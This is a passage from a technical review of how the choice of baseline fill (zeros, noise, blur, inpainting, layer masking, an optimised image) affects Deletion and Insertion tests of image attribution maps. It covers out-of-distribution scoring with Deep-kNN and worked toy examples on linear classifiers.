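| Whole-image test | One flat image to test, the same for every photograph | A different image for each photograph and each draw, so the test needs many of both |
| R-OMS, with the toy score in place of a probability | 0.375 | 0.375 on average |
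| Remove and retrain, whole image replaced | Accuracy at chance | Probably above chance |
| Mutual information, four-pixel row | 0 of 4 bits | 2.38 of 4 bits |

The toy classifier gives both baselines the same average R-OMS because it is linear and neither fill disrupts it. A real network would probably score them differently. Blücher and colleagues didn't test phase scrambling, but they did test the mean colour, which is the same as zero after normalisation. Filling with zero would therefore lower the score quickly on the standard ResNet-50 and much more slowly on the `timm` version. Phase scrambling might do badly on both networks, because it puts photographic texture next to content that doesn't match, as the fill from other training photographs does.

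Measured by mutual information, a zero baseline removes more than a full phase scramble. In a 224 × 224 photograph, the scramble preserves about 25,000 Fourier magnitudes per colour channel, about half the number of pixels. Few of these magnitudes are likely to help an ordinary classifier, so the logits could fall as far with the scramble as with zero.

Retraining on completely replaced images would show how much of the surviving information helps to identify the class. With a zero baseline, accuracy could not exceed chance, because every training image would be identical. With phase scrambling, accuracy would probably be above chance, as suggested by the network that Tan and colleagues trained to classify by magnitudes, but how far above would depend on the number of classes.

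## Measuring how unfamiliar the altered image is to the model

An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a network if it is unlike its training images. Training does little to determine how a network responds to such images, so its output can fall even when little content has been removed. Picard and colleagues cite an argument by Hase and colleagues that this response depends partly on the network's random starting weights. Two networks that agree on ordinary photographs may therefore disagree when black squares cover parts of those photographs.

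A removal order can be chosen to exploit this reaction. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, describe earlier work that optimised removal orders for the test score. The resulting orders changed the prediction as much as possible but did not reflect how the model normally behaves.

### The Deep-kNN score

Picard and colleagues measure unfamiliarity with Deep-kNN, a method from Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. It works in four steps:

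1. Run the training images through the network and store each one's penultimate features, the numbers that the last layer turns into logits. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them.
2. Run the altered image through the same network and take its penultimate features.
3. Calculate the straight-line distance from these features to those of every stored training image.
4. Report the distance to the k-th nearest training image. A larger distance means a less familiar image.

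Picard and colleagues set k to 1, so their score is the distance to the nearest training image. They based the score on the network's features because they wanted to measure how unfamiliar an image is to the model under test, not how unusual its pixels are. With k = 1, however, one odd training image can make a baseline look familiar. For example, a single almost black training photograph might do this for a black fill.

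Sun and colleagues used k = 1,000 on ImageNet, which has about 1,000 training images per class. They found that a random 1% of the training images, with k reduced to 10, worked nearly as well as the full set. With this smaller set, the score takes little enough computation to use at every step of a Deletion test.

The score makes many mistakes even on whole photographs. Sun and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, then counted how many out-of-distribution images also passed. With a normally trained ResNet-50, 54.68% passed on average. The rate was 10.90% for close-ups of textures and 78.15% for photographs of places. Noise and speckle are probably more like the textures, which is encouraging for using the score to test baselines. However, none of the test images were partly replaced photographs.

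### Removal against familiarity on a ResNet50V2

Picard and colleagues tracked the Deep-kNN score and the fall in the logits while each baseline gradually replaced the image. On a ResNet50V2, the fixed baselines that lowered the logits most also moved the images furthest from the training data. None of the eleven did well on both measures. The baseline they optimised for the network itself balanced the two better.

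They present these results as plots and give no values for individual baselines in the text. They do remark that the fills tested by Blücher and colleagues all lie towards the low-removal end of the trade-off. Those fills included the dataset's mean colour, so by this measure the mean apparently removes less than most of the alternatives and keeps images more familiar.

### Where each test collects its score

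Insertion and Deletion expose the network to unfamiliar images at different times. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the Insertion score comes from out-of-distribution (OOD) images, while Deletion builds up most of its score in relatively few steps, on images near the training data.

The 80% figure is partly a choice of cut-off. According to the plot's caption, they highlighted the steps in which each test reaches 80% of its total area and compared them with the Deep-kNN score. They give no distance above which an image counts as OOD. The plot therefore supports the claim that the steps supplying 80% of the Insertion score are mostly unfamiliar, but not a precise OOD share of 80%.

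The asymmetry follows from where each test starts. Deletion starts with the intact photograph, and a good map makes the score drop before much of the image has changed. Insertion starts with the baseline image, and a good map makes the score rise early and stay high for many steps while the fill still covers much of the image.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the Deletion score falls linearly from 1 to 0 over the first 40% of the pixels and then stays at 0, while the Insertion score rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the first 40% and then stays at 1.

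| | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pixels replaced when the test reaches 80% of its area | 22% | 16% |
| Share of the score from images with at least a quarter of the pixels replaced | 14% | 69% |
| Share of the score from images with at least half of the pixels replaced | 0% | 38% |

The first row looks similar for both tests, but Deletion gets there from an intact image and Insertion from a fully replaced one.

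Part of the contrast comes from counting the area from the first step, as the word "cumulative" in the caption suggests. A model that returned the same score for every image would reach 80% of its area after 80% of the steps in both tests. In Deletion, those steps run from 0% to 80% of the pixels replaced, and in Insertion from 100% down to 20%. Insertion would therefore look far more OOD, even though the model's score never changed.

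Picard and colleagues conclude that Insertion mainly measures how a model handles out-of-distribution images, and that it rewards maps that make the image familiar to the model again in few steps. This may be too harsh. If a network confidently recognises a goldfinch when only a tenth of the photograph is visible, the restored pixels probably contain strong evidence for the class. Disruption by the fill more naturally explains a low score than a high one, although the shape of the restored region could still contribute to a high score.

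### Images with almost no features

In the original method, Sun and colleagues scale each feature list to unit length before measuring distances:

z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

φ(x) is the list of features for image x, and ‖φ(x)‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Scaling removes the features' overall strength and keeps only their proportions.

Picard and colleagues probably did not scale the features. They argue that the Deep-kNN score of an image whose features are all zero would be limited by the training image with the shortest feature vector. This is true for unscaled features, because the distance from zero to any point is that point's length. The argument fails for scaled features, because scaling a vector of zeros would mean dividing by zero.

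The difference matters for flat or faint fills. Suppose a network has only two features, and the first is also the logit of the tested class. Its three training images have features (8, 0), (0, 8) and (3, 0).

| Image | Features | Logit | Distance, unscaled | Distance, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact photograph | (6, 2) | 6 | 2.83 | 0.32 |
| First fill | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | 2.72 | 0.77 |
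| Second fill | (0.3, 0) | 0.3 | 2.70 | 0 |
| Empty image | (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | Undefined |

Without scaling, the first fill seems slightly more familiar than the intact photograph. With scaling, it is more than twice as far from the training data as the photograph. The second fill lowers the logit by the same amount but appears perfectly familiar after scaling, because its faint features happen to have the same proportions as those of two training images. Scaling therefore solves one problem but creates another, because small chance variations determine the proportions of very weak features.

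In practice, scaling usually helps a great deal. Sun and colleagues report that it improved the error rate by 61.05% on an ImageNet network trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together. With scaling, 38.47% of OOD images passed as familiar, which implies that nearly all did without it. They attribute this to familiar images having stronger features, so that they could lie further from each other than weak OOD images did. Later papers have kept the scaling, including *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025).

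In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found a similar weakness in another feature-based score, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of each class. They link this weakness to synthetic images, such as plain black or single-colour ones, which can produce weak features and pass as familiar. When they shrank the features of OOD photographs in one transformer to about half their original strength, every photograph passed as familiar, and this was still true when all the features were zero.

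Scaling largely fixed the problem. On 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, the unscaled score failed 5, 10 and 14 tests for three networks, while the scaled score failed none. Müller and Hein also found that photographs of unknown objects often had stronger features than ImageNet photographs, so Sun and colleagues' explanation does not apply to every network and every kind of out-of-distribution image.

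If Picard and colleagues did use unscaled features, their score may make flat colours and noise look more familiar than they are, and so understate the trade-off among the fixed baselines. It could also favour their optimised baseline, which is designed to have features close to zero.

### How much of the trade-off is built in

Both measurements come from the same features, so some connection between them is unavoidable. The last layer multiplies the features by weights and adds constants, so the mean logit is w · φ(x) + b, where w holds the average weights over all classes and b is the average constant. For any altered image x and training image t, the difference between their mean logits is at most

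‖w‖ × ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖

A baseline that pushes the mean logit below that of every training image must therefore move the features away from all of them. If the mean logit is 2 below the lowest training value and ‖w‖ is 0.5, the features are at least 4 units from those of the nearest training image. If the mean logit stays within the training range, the formula sets no minimum distance.

Every ImageNet photograph belongs to one of the classes, so the network was trained on few, if any, images without evidence for some class. An image that is neutral to the network will usually be unlike its training images for that reason alone.

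The trade-off between removal and familiarity depends on how removal is defined. If a random training photograph replaces the whole image, it reveals nothing about the original, so removal is perfect by mutual information. The replacement is also perfectly familiar, with a 1-nearest-neighbour distance of exactly zero. By the logit criterion, however, it removes very little, because it contains strong evidence for its own class.

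Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) provide evidence in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that unfamiliarity can itself lower a network's output. They tested networks on eight datasets with shifts such as added noise or drawings in place of photographs. As the images became less familiar, the predictions moved towards a constant close to the best guess a model could make without seeing the input. In the networks they examined more closely, features in the later layers became weaker, so the learned constants increasingly determined the output.

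A baseline could therefore score well on removal because it is unfamiliar to the model, even if much of the content remains. But Kang and colleagues found that adversarial images, which are designed to fool a network, did not follow this pattern. Some of the pure baseline images that Picard and colleagues tested also did not follow it, since the network classified them confidently.

The trade-off is therefore best read as a pattern among eleven fixed baselines under one pair of measurements. Repeating the comparison with unit-length features, and again with features from a separately trained network, would be a useful check. If the baselines kept roughly the same order, the shared features would be a less likely explanation. Features from the separate network could not measure how unfamiliar the images are to the original one, so the first measurement would still be needed.

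### Other scores for unfamiliarity

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) groups OOD scores by whether they use a model of the data's probability, the error in reconstructing an image, the classifier's logits or its internal features.

Logit-based scores are a bad choice for studying this trade-off. MaxLogit is the largest logit, and the energy score combines all the logits into one number, log Σ exp(logit). With both, a low value is taken as a sign that the image is out-of-distribution (OOD). If a baseline lowers the logits, the same drop would count both as removing content and as making the image unfamiliar.

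Feature-based scores avoid this complete overlap but vary more between networks. *CORE* (2026) found that, of the categories it compared, these scores had the largest performance gap between convolutional networks and transformers. An evaluator should therefore not compare raw Deep-kNN distances from a ResNet with those from a transformer.

A separate classifier trained to distinguish altered images from intact ones would not depend on the tested network. Kang and colleagues used such a classifier to score whole datasets, where 0.5 means it could not tell the images apart and 1 means it always could. Baselines would probably almost always score close to 1, since Rong and colleagues' small detector easily found mean-coloured pixels, so the score may not be able to rank the more obvious fills.

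In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to judging familiarity with a classifier trained only on familiar classes, because its training does not require it to learn what makes other images different. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with a score of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. They argue that generative models also have limits, partly because these models can assign higher probability to out-of-distribution images than to familiar ones.

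The objection matters less here than in general OOD detection, because the evaluator wants to know how the tested network represents the altered image. But a low Deep-kNN score still doesn't prove that the fill left the network's predictions undisturbed. The altered photographs that Jain and colleagues' ResNet-50 misclassified as crossword puzzles may well have features close to those of real crosswords in the training set, in which case Deep-kNN would give them a low score, marking them as familiar.

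### Recent ways to limit the effect

Removing pixels at random is one way to estimate the damage from unfamiliar images. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the random score as a lower bound and measures how far real attribution methods are from it. Its results suggest that transformers are more robust to out-of-distribution inputs than convolutional networks. For video, *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) similarly compares each deletion with a random one of the same size.

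The random version controls for the amount of fill but not its shape, which also affects how much the fill disturbs the network. An evaluator could reduce the difference in shape by applying another photograph's mask, which covers different content.

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) used IROF, a version of Deletion that removes whole segments, to compare fills on satellite images. When the most relevant segments were removed first, the test's reliability score was 0.64 for the mean colour, 0.61 for black and 0.58 for uniform noise. Removing the least relevant segments first raised the score for the mean colour to 0.75. The study attributes the mean colour's advantage partly to fewer out-of-distribution images, but the removal order made a bigger difference than the fill. Removing the least relevant segments first produces images like those in Insertion,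 so the result seems to conflict with Picard and colleagues' doubts about that test.

Some fills are almost certain to be unfamiliar. On breast MRI scans, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) used "black" and "white" values ten standard deviations from the mean, outside the range of the test images. It compared these with filling with each scan's minimum value and with hiding patches from a transformer's attention. It also separately reported the area under the first 30% of the curve, which emphasises the regions ranked highest and leaves out the steps in which the fill covers most of the image.

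Retraining avoids the problem of an unfamiliar fill, but Cai and colleagues found that ROAR leaves pixels with negative scores in place, and these may lie on the object itself. For example, a cat's ear could count against one breed because it is stronger evidence for another. The retrained network can learn from these pixels and reach high accuracy, which makes a good attribution map look bad.

Their remedy is to keep the highest-ranked pixels, remove the rest and retrain. A good map should then allow high accuracy. In a faster version, KAFT-C, they retrain only the last layer of the original network. Using 10% of the data and 10% of the training epochs made this about 100 times faster than full retraining.

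KAFT-C keeps the earlier layers fixed, so it stays closer to the model that the maps are meant to explain. Since the altered images produce the same features as before, their Deep-kNN scores don't change. KAFT-C changes only how the last layer uses those features. This change can correct a regular shift in the features, much as Sridhar and colleagues' linear correction does for the logits, but it cannot recover evidence that the earlier layers failed to detect because of the fill.

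## Baselines computed from the surrounding image or from the model

KAFT-C retrains part of the model to suit the fill, while other approaches leave its weights unchanged. Blur and inpainting compute the fill from the photograph, and layer masking changes how a convolutional network processes the gap. Picard and colleagues search for an image that one particular network treats as empty.

### Blur

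A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell curve whose standard deviation, σ, sets the width of the blur. Blurring removes fine detail but keeps the low spatial frequencies, which carry the broad layout of light and colour. A small σ leaves the photograph almost untouched, and as σ grows, the baseline approaches a flat fill with the image's mean colour.

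The share of contrast that survives depends on σ and on the size of the detail. For soft-edged stripes that are each w pixels wide, it is

exp(−4.93 × σ² / w²)

Jain and colleagues used a Gaussian filter with σ = 10 and could still roughly tell the label of photographs they had blurred completely. One reason is that the filter was only 21 pixels wide, which cuts the bell curve off one standard deviation from its centre and reduces the effective standard deviation to about 5.6. The table compares this filter with full Gaussian filters and with the 23-pixel moving average that *FRInGe* uses on images 224 pixels wide.

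| Filter | Contrast left, 8-pixel stripes | 16-pixel stripes | 28-pixel stripes | 56-pixel stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 5 | 15% | 62% | 85% | 96% |
| Gaussian, σ = 10, cut off at 21 pixels | 11%, light and dark swapped | 50% | 81% | 95% |
| Moving average, 23 pixels | 22%, light and dark swapped | 34% | 75% | 93% |
| Gaussian, σ = 10 | 0% | 15% | 53% | 85% |
| Gaussian, σ = 20 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 53% |

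A bird that fills half the width of the photograph has a body and wings about 56 pixels across, and even a blur with σ = 20 leaves half of their contrast. Reducing the contrast of stripes of width w to 5% of its original level requires a σ of about 0.78w, which is 44 pixels for the bird's body and wings. Evaluators who use a blur should report the filter's size in pixels as well as σ, because the two filters with σ = 10 in the table differ greatly.

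On the four-by-four patch, a three-pixel moving average turns each row into 0.9, 0.63, 0.37, and 0.1. The toy classifier still gives the fully blurred patch a score of 0.53, compared with 0.8 for the original.

Blur also reduced missingness bias in Jain and colleagues' tests, but probably in part because it doesn't remove all of the content.

Blur is still a standard choice for Insertion. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, follow RISE in using zeros for Deletion and a Gaussian blur for Insertion. They also describe Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the image, which keeps the image's average brightness and contrast but none of its layout. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) also computes its noise separately for each image, to keep the altered image close to the training data. Matching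 the mean and variance doesn't remove the strong fine texture of pixel noise, so the fill still looks like static.

### Inpainting

Inpainting fills a gap with content that fits its surroundings. Blücher and colleagues tested two versions. The classical one, from the OpenCV software library, computes the missing pixels from the values around the gap and gives the same result every time. The other uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It fills the gap with random noise, then removes the noise over many steps, guided by the visible pixels. It can generate new texture and whole objects, and each run gives a different result.

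The main argument for inpainting is that the altered image still looks like a photograph. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) makes this argument and cites medical studies in which inpainting removed tumours or replaced lesions with realistic healthy tissue. Diffusion inpainting scored highest in Blücher and colleagues' R-OMS results, which supports the argument.

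Picard and colleagues object that an inpainter can put back the evidence the evaluator is trying to remove. Their example is a husky that a model recognises by the snow behind it. An accurate attribution map ranks the snow highest, so Deletion removes it first. The inpainter then fills the gap with more snow, because snow fits the surroundings. The score hardly changes, so the accurate map looks wrong. When Deletion reaches the dog, the inpainter may fill that area with snow too, which adds evidence for the class. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* raises a similar concern about a dog's snout, which a generative model may redraw.

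They also show a diffusion model producing nearly the same picture for two quite different masks, one with scattered random pixels and one with a more structured pattern. A Deletion test could then give a random map and an informative one the same score. They report no measured scores for this single illustration, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

### Two questions about a missing region

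The disagreement is largely about what the test should ask. Blücher and colleagues define the prediction for a partly visible image as an average over possible fills:

f(visible part) = average of f(visible part, fill), with the fill drawn from q

Here f is the probability of the class, and q is the distribution the fill is drawn from. If q is the conditional distribution, the fill has to be plausible given the visible part of the image, so the average estimates what the model would predict from that part. If q is the marginal distribution, the fill is drawn without regard to the visible part, so the average estimates what the model predicts once the content is removed and not reconstructed from its surroundings.

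A perfect inpainter and a marginal fill can give very different scores on the example patch. Suppose the only possible images are this patch and its mirror image, and both are equally common. An evaluator removes the bright left half. Because the right half is dark, the left must have been bright, so a perfect inpainter restores it and the score stays at 0.8. A marginal fill is equally likely to be bright or dark, so the score averages 0.4.

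In this toy example, the inpainter can rebuild the whole patch from a single remaining pixel. The score therefore stays at 0.8 for the first fifteen steps of Deletion and averages 0 only at the last, when no pixels remain to guide the fill. Every attribution map, including a random one, gets a Deletion score of 0.75, even though the classifier computes its score from all sixteen pixels and some maps describe that calculation better than others.

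Inpainting is the right choice for testing whether a region contributes anything that the rest of the image doesn't already imply. But deletion is supposed to test which pixels the model used, and the husky objection is sound for that purpose because a model can use pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours.

Constant colours, independent noise and content from a random training photograph do not depend on the visible part of the image, so they test what happens when the content is gone. However, the model may respond to the mismatch between the replacement and its surroundings instead of to the missing content. The image mean, permutation and blur fall between these baselines and those that predict the missing content, because they keep some information from the original without trying to fill the gap plausibly.

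Blücher and colleagues found that diffusion inpainting behaves much like token dropping, but this only partly answers the objection because they removed regions at random. If an attribution map ranks all the snow highest, removing regions in that order systematically removes one kind of evidence. The two methods should then give different results, because dropping tokens reduces the visible snow while inpainting keeps replacing it.

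Replacing a lesion with inpainted healthy tissue tests what the model would predict if the patient were healthy in that spot. This works only if the inpainter reliably produces healthy tissue. An inpainter trained on both healthy and diseased scans could restore the lesion from subtle signs around it.

### Side effects of the inpainting model

Even when inpainting suits the question, the result depends on a second network. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) measures how descriptions of a scene change after a generative model removes an object. It identifies two possible confounds: the fill reflects the tendencies of the particular inpainter, and the inpainter may also alter parts of the scene outside the mask. To check for the first, the study regenerated all its images with a very different inpainter, and its main finding held. An evaluator can repeat a Deletion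 test in the same way to check whether the ranking of attribution methods depends on the inpainter.

Many diffusion models change pixels outside the mask because they work on a compressed version of the image and have to rebuild every pixel at the end. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) found that software for detecting generated images relied on traces of this rebuilding across the whole picture. The classifier under test might respond to these traces too. The same paper suggests pasting the original pixels back outside the mask after generation. This can leave seams, but standard blending software can remove them.

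Invented content can also push the prediction towards another class. Blücher and colleagues suggest averaging over several fills, though this increases the computation in proportion. Diffusion already takes far more computation than the alternatives, and a Deletion test needs a new fill at every step because the removed region keeps growing. They also found that both inpainters did worse with irregular segments that followed the objects in the photograph than with simpler shapes, and attribution maps often produce such irregular regions.

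### Layer masking

Convolutional networks cannot drop part of their input, but they can be made to ignore most of what happens inside a gap. Sriram Balasubramanian and Soheil Feizi do this with layer masking, which they introduce in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network's weights stay the same, but every layer receives a mask along with its usual input. At each convolutional layer, the procedure has four steps:

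1. Set all values inside the gap to zero.
2. Fill a border strip inside the gap with the average of the neighbouring visible values, working inwards until the strip is at least as wide as the layer's filter.
3. Apply the filter as usual.
4. Update the mask for the next layer, marking an output as visible if at least one of its inputs was visible.

The last pooling layer averages over the visible positions only, so the gap does not dilute the result.

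The border strip is meant to prevent false edges, because filters that detect edges would respond strongly if the visible image stopped abruptly at a block of zeros. When the four inner pixels of the example patch are missing, the strip fills the left two with 0.74 and the right two with 0.26, which softens the original edge much as noisy linear imputation does. Unlike that method, layer masking clears the gap and fills the strip again at each later layer for as long as the mask still contains a gap.

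Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, removing 16-by-16-pixel patches in three orders. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, where a higher value means the network kept more of its accuracy.

| Order of removal | Black | Mean colour | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Most salient first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Least salient first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |

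With layer masking, removing the most salient patches does more harm than removing random ones, the reverse of what happens with black or the mean colour. Much of the benefit comes from the border strip. Averaged over several segment types and removal orders, the area was 0.560 with the strip, 0.450 with zeros in its place and 0.440 with the mean colour.

They also tested how much the outline of the gap reveals. They masked the object in each photograph exactly, then cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which kept the masked area the same but removed the object's shape. If the outline helps the network, accuracy should stay relatively high with the intact mask. Layer masking had the lowest average accuracy with the intact mask and the highest with the rearranged one, which suggests that it reveals the least through shape. Black sometimes misled the network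 in a different way, and photographs of prairie grouse with the bird blacked out were often classified as "black grouse".

For a ResNet-50 trained on images with grey patches, average accuracy with black or grey fills matched or exceeded accuracy with layer masking, though the network still used the outline of the masked region for some classes, such as sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that the best way to mask depends on the images and the purpose.

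The rule for updating the mask limits layer masking in Deletion tests that remove single pixels. The first filter in a ResNet-50 covers 7 by 7 pixels. If a gap is narrower than 7 pixels, every position of the filter includes at least one visible pixel, so the next layer's mask has no gap. The network then processes the neighbour averages as ordinary content. For scattered pixels, layer masking therefore does little more than fill each one from its neighbours, which in a photograph restores much of the removed content.

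Sridhar and colleagues group layer masking with other remedies that alter the architecture. They point out that such changes take work to adapt to a new architecture and cannot be made when the model is available only through an online interface.

### An image optimised to be empty

Picard and colleagues conclude from the failures of other baselines that the fill should not depend on the photograph being tested, because it may then restore the removed content. They also conclude that it should depend on the model, because an image that looks empty to people can contain class evidence for a network. They therefore search for an image that brings the features in the network's penultimate layer as close to zero as possible.

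The search builds on feature visualisation, which generates an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. If the search can change every pixel freely, it tends to produce noisy images full of fine patterns. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, avoid this by fixing the image's Fourier magnitudes at the average for natural photographs and changing only the phases. Picard and colleagues keep this constraint but minimise activity instead of maximising it:

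φ* = the phases φ that minimise ‖ fₗ( F⁻¹( r × e^(iφ) ) ) ‖²

x* = F⁻¹( r × e^(iφ*) )

- r holds the average magnitude of each wave over a set of photographs such as ImageNet. It needs to be calculated only once.
- φ holds the phase of each wave, and e^(iφ) combines these phases with the magnitudes.
- F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns the waves back into an image.
- fₗ is the network up to its penultimate layer, so its output is the list of features.
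- ‖ … ‖² is the sum of the squared features, which is zero only if every feature is zero.
- x* is the finished baseline image.

At each step, the software builds the image from the current phases, runs it through the network and calculates how a small change in each phase would affect the sum. It then adjusts the phases to reduce the sum. Deletion copies its replacement pixels from the finished image, which is the same for every photograph.

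If the features reach zero, the logits equal the last layer's biases. The fill values also contain no information about the original photograph, because the search never uses it. But the outline of the replaced region and any mismatch in texture remain visible.

Suppose such a search uses the toy classifier's score as its only feature and keeps the magnitudes of one row of the example patch, (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1). Only the position of one wave can then change. The score is zero for both (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1). These rows keep the full contrast of the original, so an image can have no effect on a model without looking empty.

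The two solutions are equally good by the formula but give different results in a Deletion test. Replacing only the first pixel of the original row leaves the score at 0.8 with one solution and lowers it to 0.4 with the other. With a real network, the search adjusts thousands of phases and may have many solutions, so its starting point could affect the test result.

Picard and colleagues generated baselines for nine models trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the images looked very different from one model to another. They attribute this to differences in architecture, training data and data augmentation. Some of the variation may instead come from the search, which could find different images for the same model. Running the search several times on one model would show how much of the variation it causes.

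### How much the optimised baseline improves the trade-off

Picard and colleagues report a better trade-off between removal and familiarity for the optimised baseline than for the fixed ones. But the comparison favours the optimised baseline, because the search optimises nearly the same quantities the comparison measures. Once the features are zero, the logits and the unscaled distance to the nearest training image are determined. A good result on both measures therefore shows mainly that the search worked.

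A short distance is also weak evidence that the image resembles those the network was trained on. Kang and colleagues found that the small networks they examined produced weaker features for unfamiliar images, namely rotated digits and noisy photographs. If this holds more widely, searching for an image with weak features moves its features towards those that unfamiliar images produce. Fixing the magnitudes gives the image a natural balance of coarse and fine detail, but that alone does not make it resemble a photograph.

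The search may also stop before the features reach zero. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to find the best solution, but argue that the baseline still improved the trade-off. An evaluator can check the baseline by comparing the length of its feature vector with the lengths for ordinary photographs, and by looking at the class probabilities the model assigns to it.

A more serious limitation is that the formula covers only the complete baseline image. During most of a Deletion test, the network receives part of the baseline next to part of a photograph, and nothing in the objective makes that combination neutral. Fel and colleagues explain that images found by optimisation can lose their effect after a small change, so they apply random crops and add noise during the search to make their own images more robust. The objective that Picard and colleagues print has no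 such step. Adding random masks and real photographs to the search would come closer to the conditions of the test.

Measurements that the search did not target would provide more independent evidence. For instance, an evaluator could check whether the baseline separates a map made for the tested network from a random map or one made for another network.

Using a different baseline for each model also makes scores harder to compare between models. If one network gets a lower Deletion score than another, its attribution maps may be better, or its baseline image may disrupt the photographs more. Attribution methods can still be compared within one network, because they can all share the same baseline image. Publishing the image file with the scores would let others repeat the test without running the search again.

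## How the baseline changes the ranking of attribution methods

The choice of baseline may change which attribution method ranks first, even when all the methods are tested on the same network with the same baseline. This happens even with a linear model, where one can work out the best removal order by hand.

### The best order for a linear model

A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

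f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Replacing pixel i with a constant c lowers the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − c), whatever has happened to the other pixels. Let d₁ be the drop from the first pixel replaced, d₂ the drop from the second, and so on. The first drop counts at all n steps of Deletion, the second at n − 1 steps and the last only at the final step, so

Deletion = n × f(x) − (n × d₁ + (n − 1) × d₂ + … + 1 × dₙ)

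If a pixel with a smaller drop comes just before one with a larger drop, swapping their order lowers Deletion by the difference between the two drops. Deletion is therefore lowest when pixels are replaced in descending order of wᵢ(xᵢ − c). Replacing a pixel raises the score when this product is negative, so those pixels go last.

A linear model with weights w = (1, 3, −2) and bias b = 0 gives the intact three-pixel image x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) a score of 0.5.

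| Constant c | Drops for pixels 1, 2, 3 | Deletion, order 1, 2, 3 | Deletion, order 1, 3, 2 | Deletion, order 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0.9, 0.6, −1.0 | **−1.4** | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.45 (a dataset mean) | 0.45, −0.75, −0.1 | 1.75 | **1.1** | 1.65 |
| 1 (white) | −0.1, −2.4, 1.0 | 5.6 | 2.2 | **1.1** |

Each colour has a different best order, in bold. The best order changes at c = 0.32 and again at c = 0.63.

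Picard and colleagues worked out what six attribution methods return for a linear model. Gradient-Input, which multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, gives wᵢxᵢ. Occlusion, which replaces one pixel at a time with zero, gives the same scores. Integrated Gradients from a black start and RISE with a zero fill also put the pixels in this order, so all four methods produce 1, 2, 3 and are optimal for the zero baseline. (The published formula for Integrated Gradients is half the correct value, but this doesn't affect the order.)

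With a fill or starting value of 0.45, Occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients produce the order 1, 3, 2 instead. Gradient-Input has no such setting, but its order depends on the pixel units. If the network takes normalised values, multiplying by the input means multiplying by the distance from the dataset mean, which also gives 1, 3, 2. Two papers can therefore test Gradient-Input on equivalent models and get different maps.

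The other two methods, Saliency (the plain gradient) and SmoothGrad, both return the weights themselves. This gives the order 2, 1, 3, or the order 2, 3, 1 if the software takes absolute values. Neither order is best for any baseline colour between black and white in this example.

### The proposition about uniform noise

The section on noise gave a counterexample to the proposition by Picard and colleagues that Saliency and SmoothGrad are optimal for added uniform noise. The proposition is wrong for linear models in general, because the best order is the exact reverse. Adding the noise to pixel i raises the score by wᵢ/2 on average, so the score stays low longest when noise is added to the pixel with the lowest weight first and the highest weight last. In the counterexample, that order is 3, 1, 2.

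The average scores confirm this:

| Order | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 (ascending weights) | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2, 1, 3 (Saliency) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

Saliency produces the worst of the six possible orders. The proof correctly reduces the problem to minimising a sum in which the earliest pixels count most, but its last step puts the largest weights first, which maximises the sum. The proof for the zero baseline has the same error, but it also counts the removed pixels instead of the remaining ones. The two errors cancel, so the zero-baseline proposition is correct.

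The broader claim still holds because the best order depends on the baseline. It is 1, 2, 3 for zero and 3, 1, 2 for added noise. Saliency would be optimal if the evaluator darkened every pixel by the same amount. If the added noise averaged zero, all orders would score the same on average.

Replacing pixels with uniform noise gives a different result. The average replacement value is 0.5, so the best order follows wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5). The values are 0.4, −0.9 and 0, so the order is 1, 3, 2, the same as with the dataset mean. The experiments by Picard and colleagues probably replaced pixels, so neither the proposition nor its correction predicts their results with noise.

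### Models that are not linear

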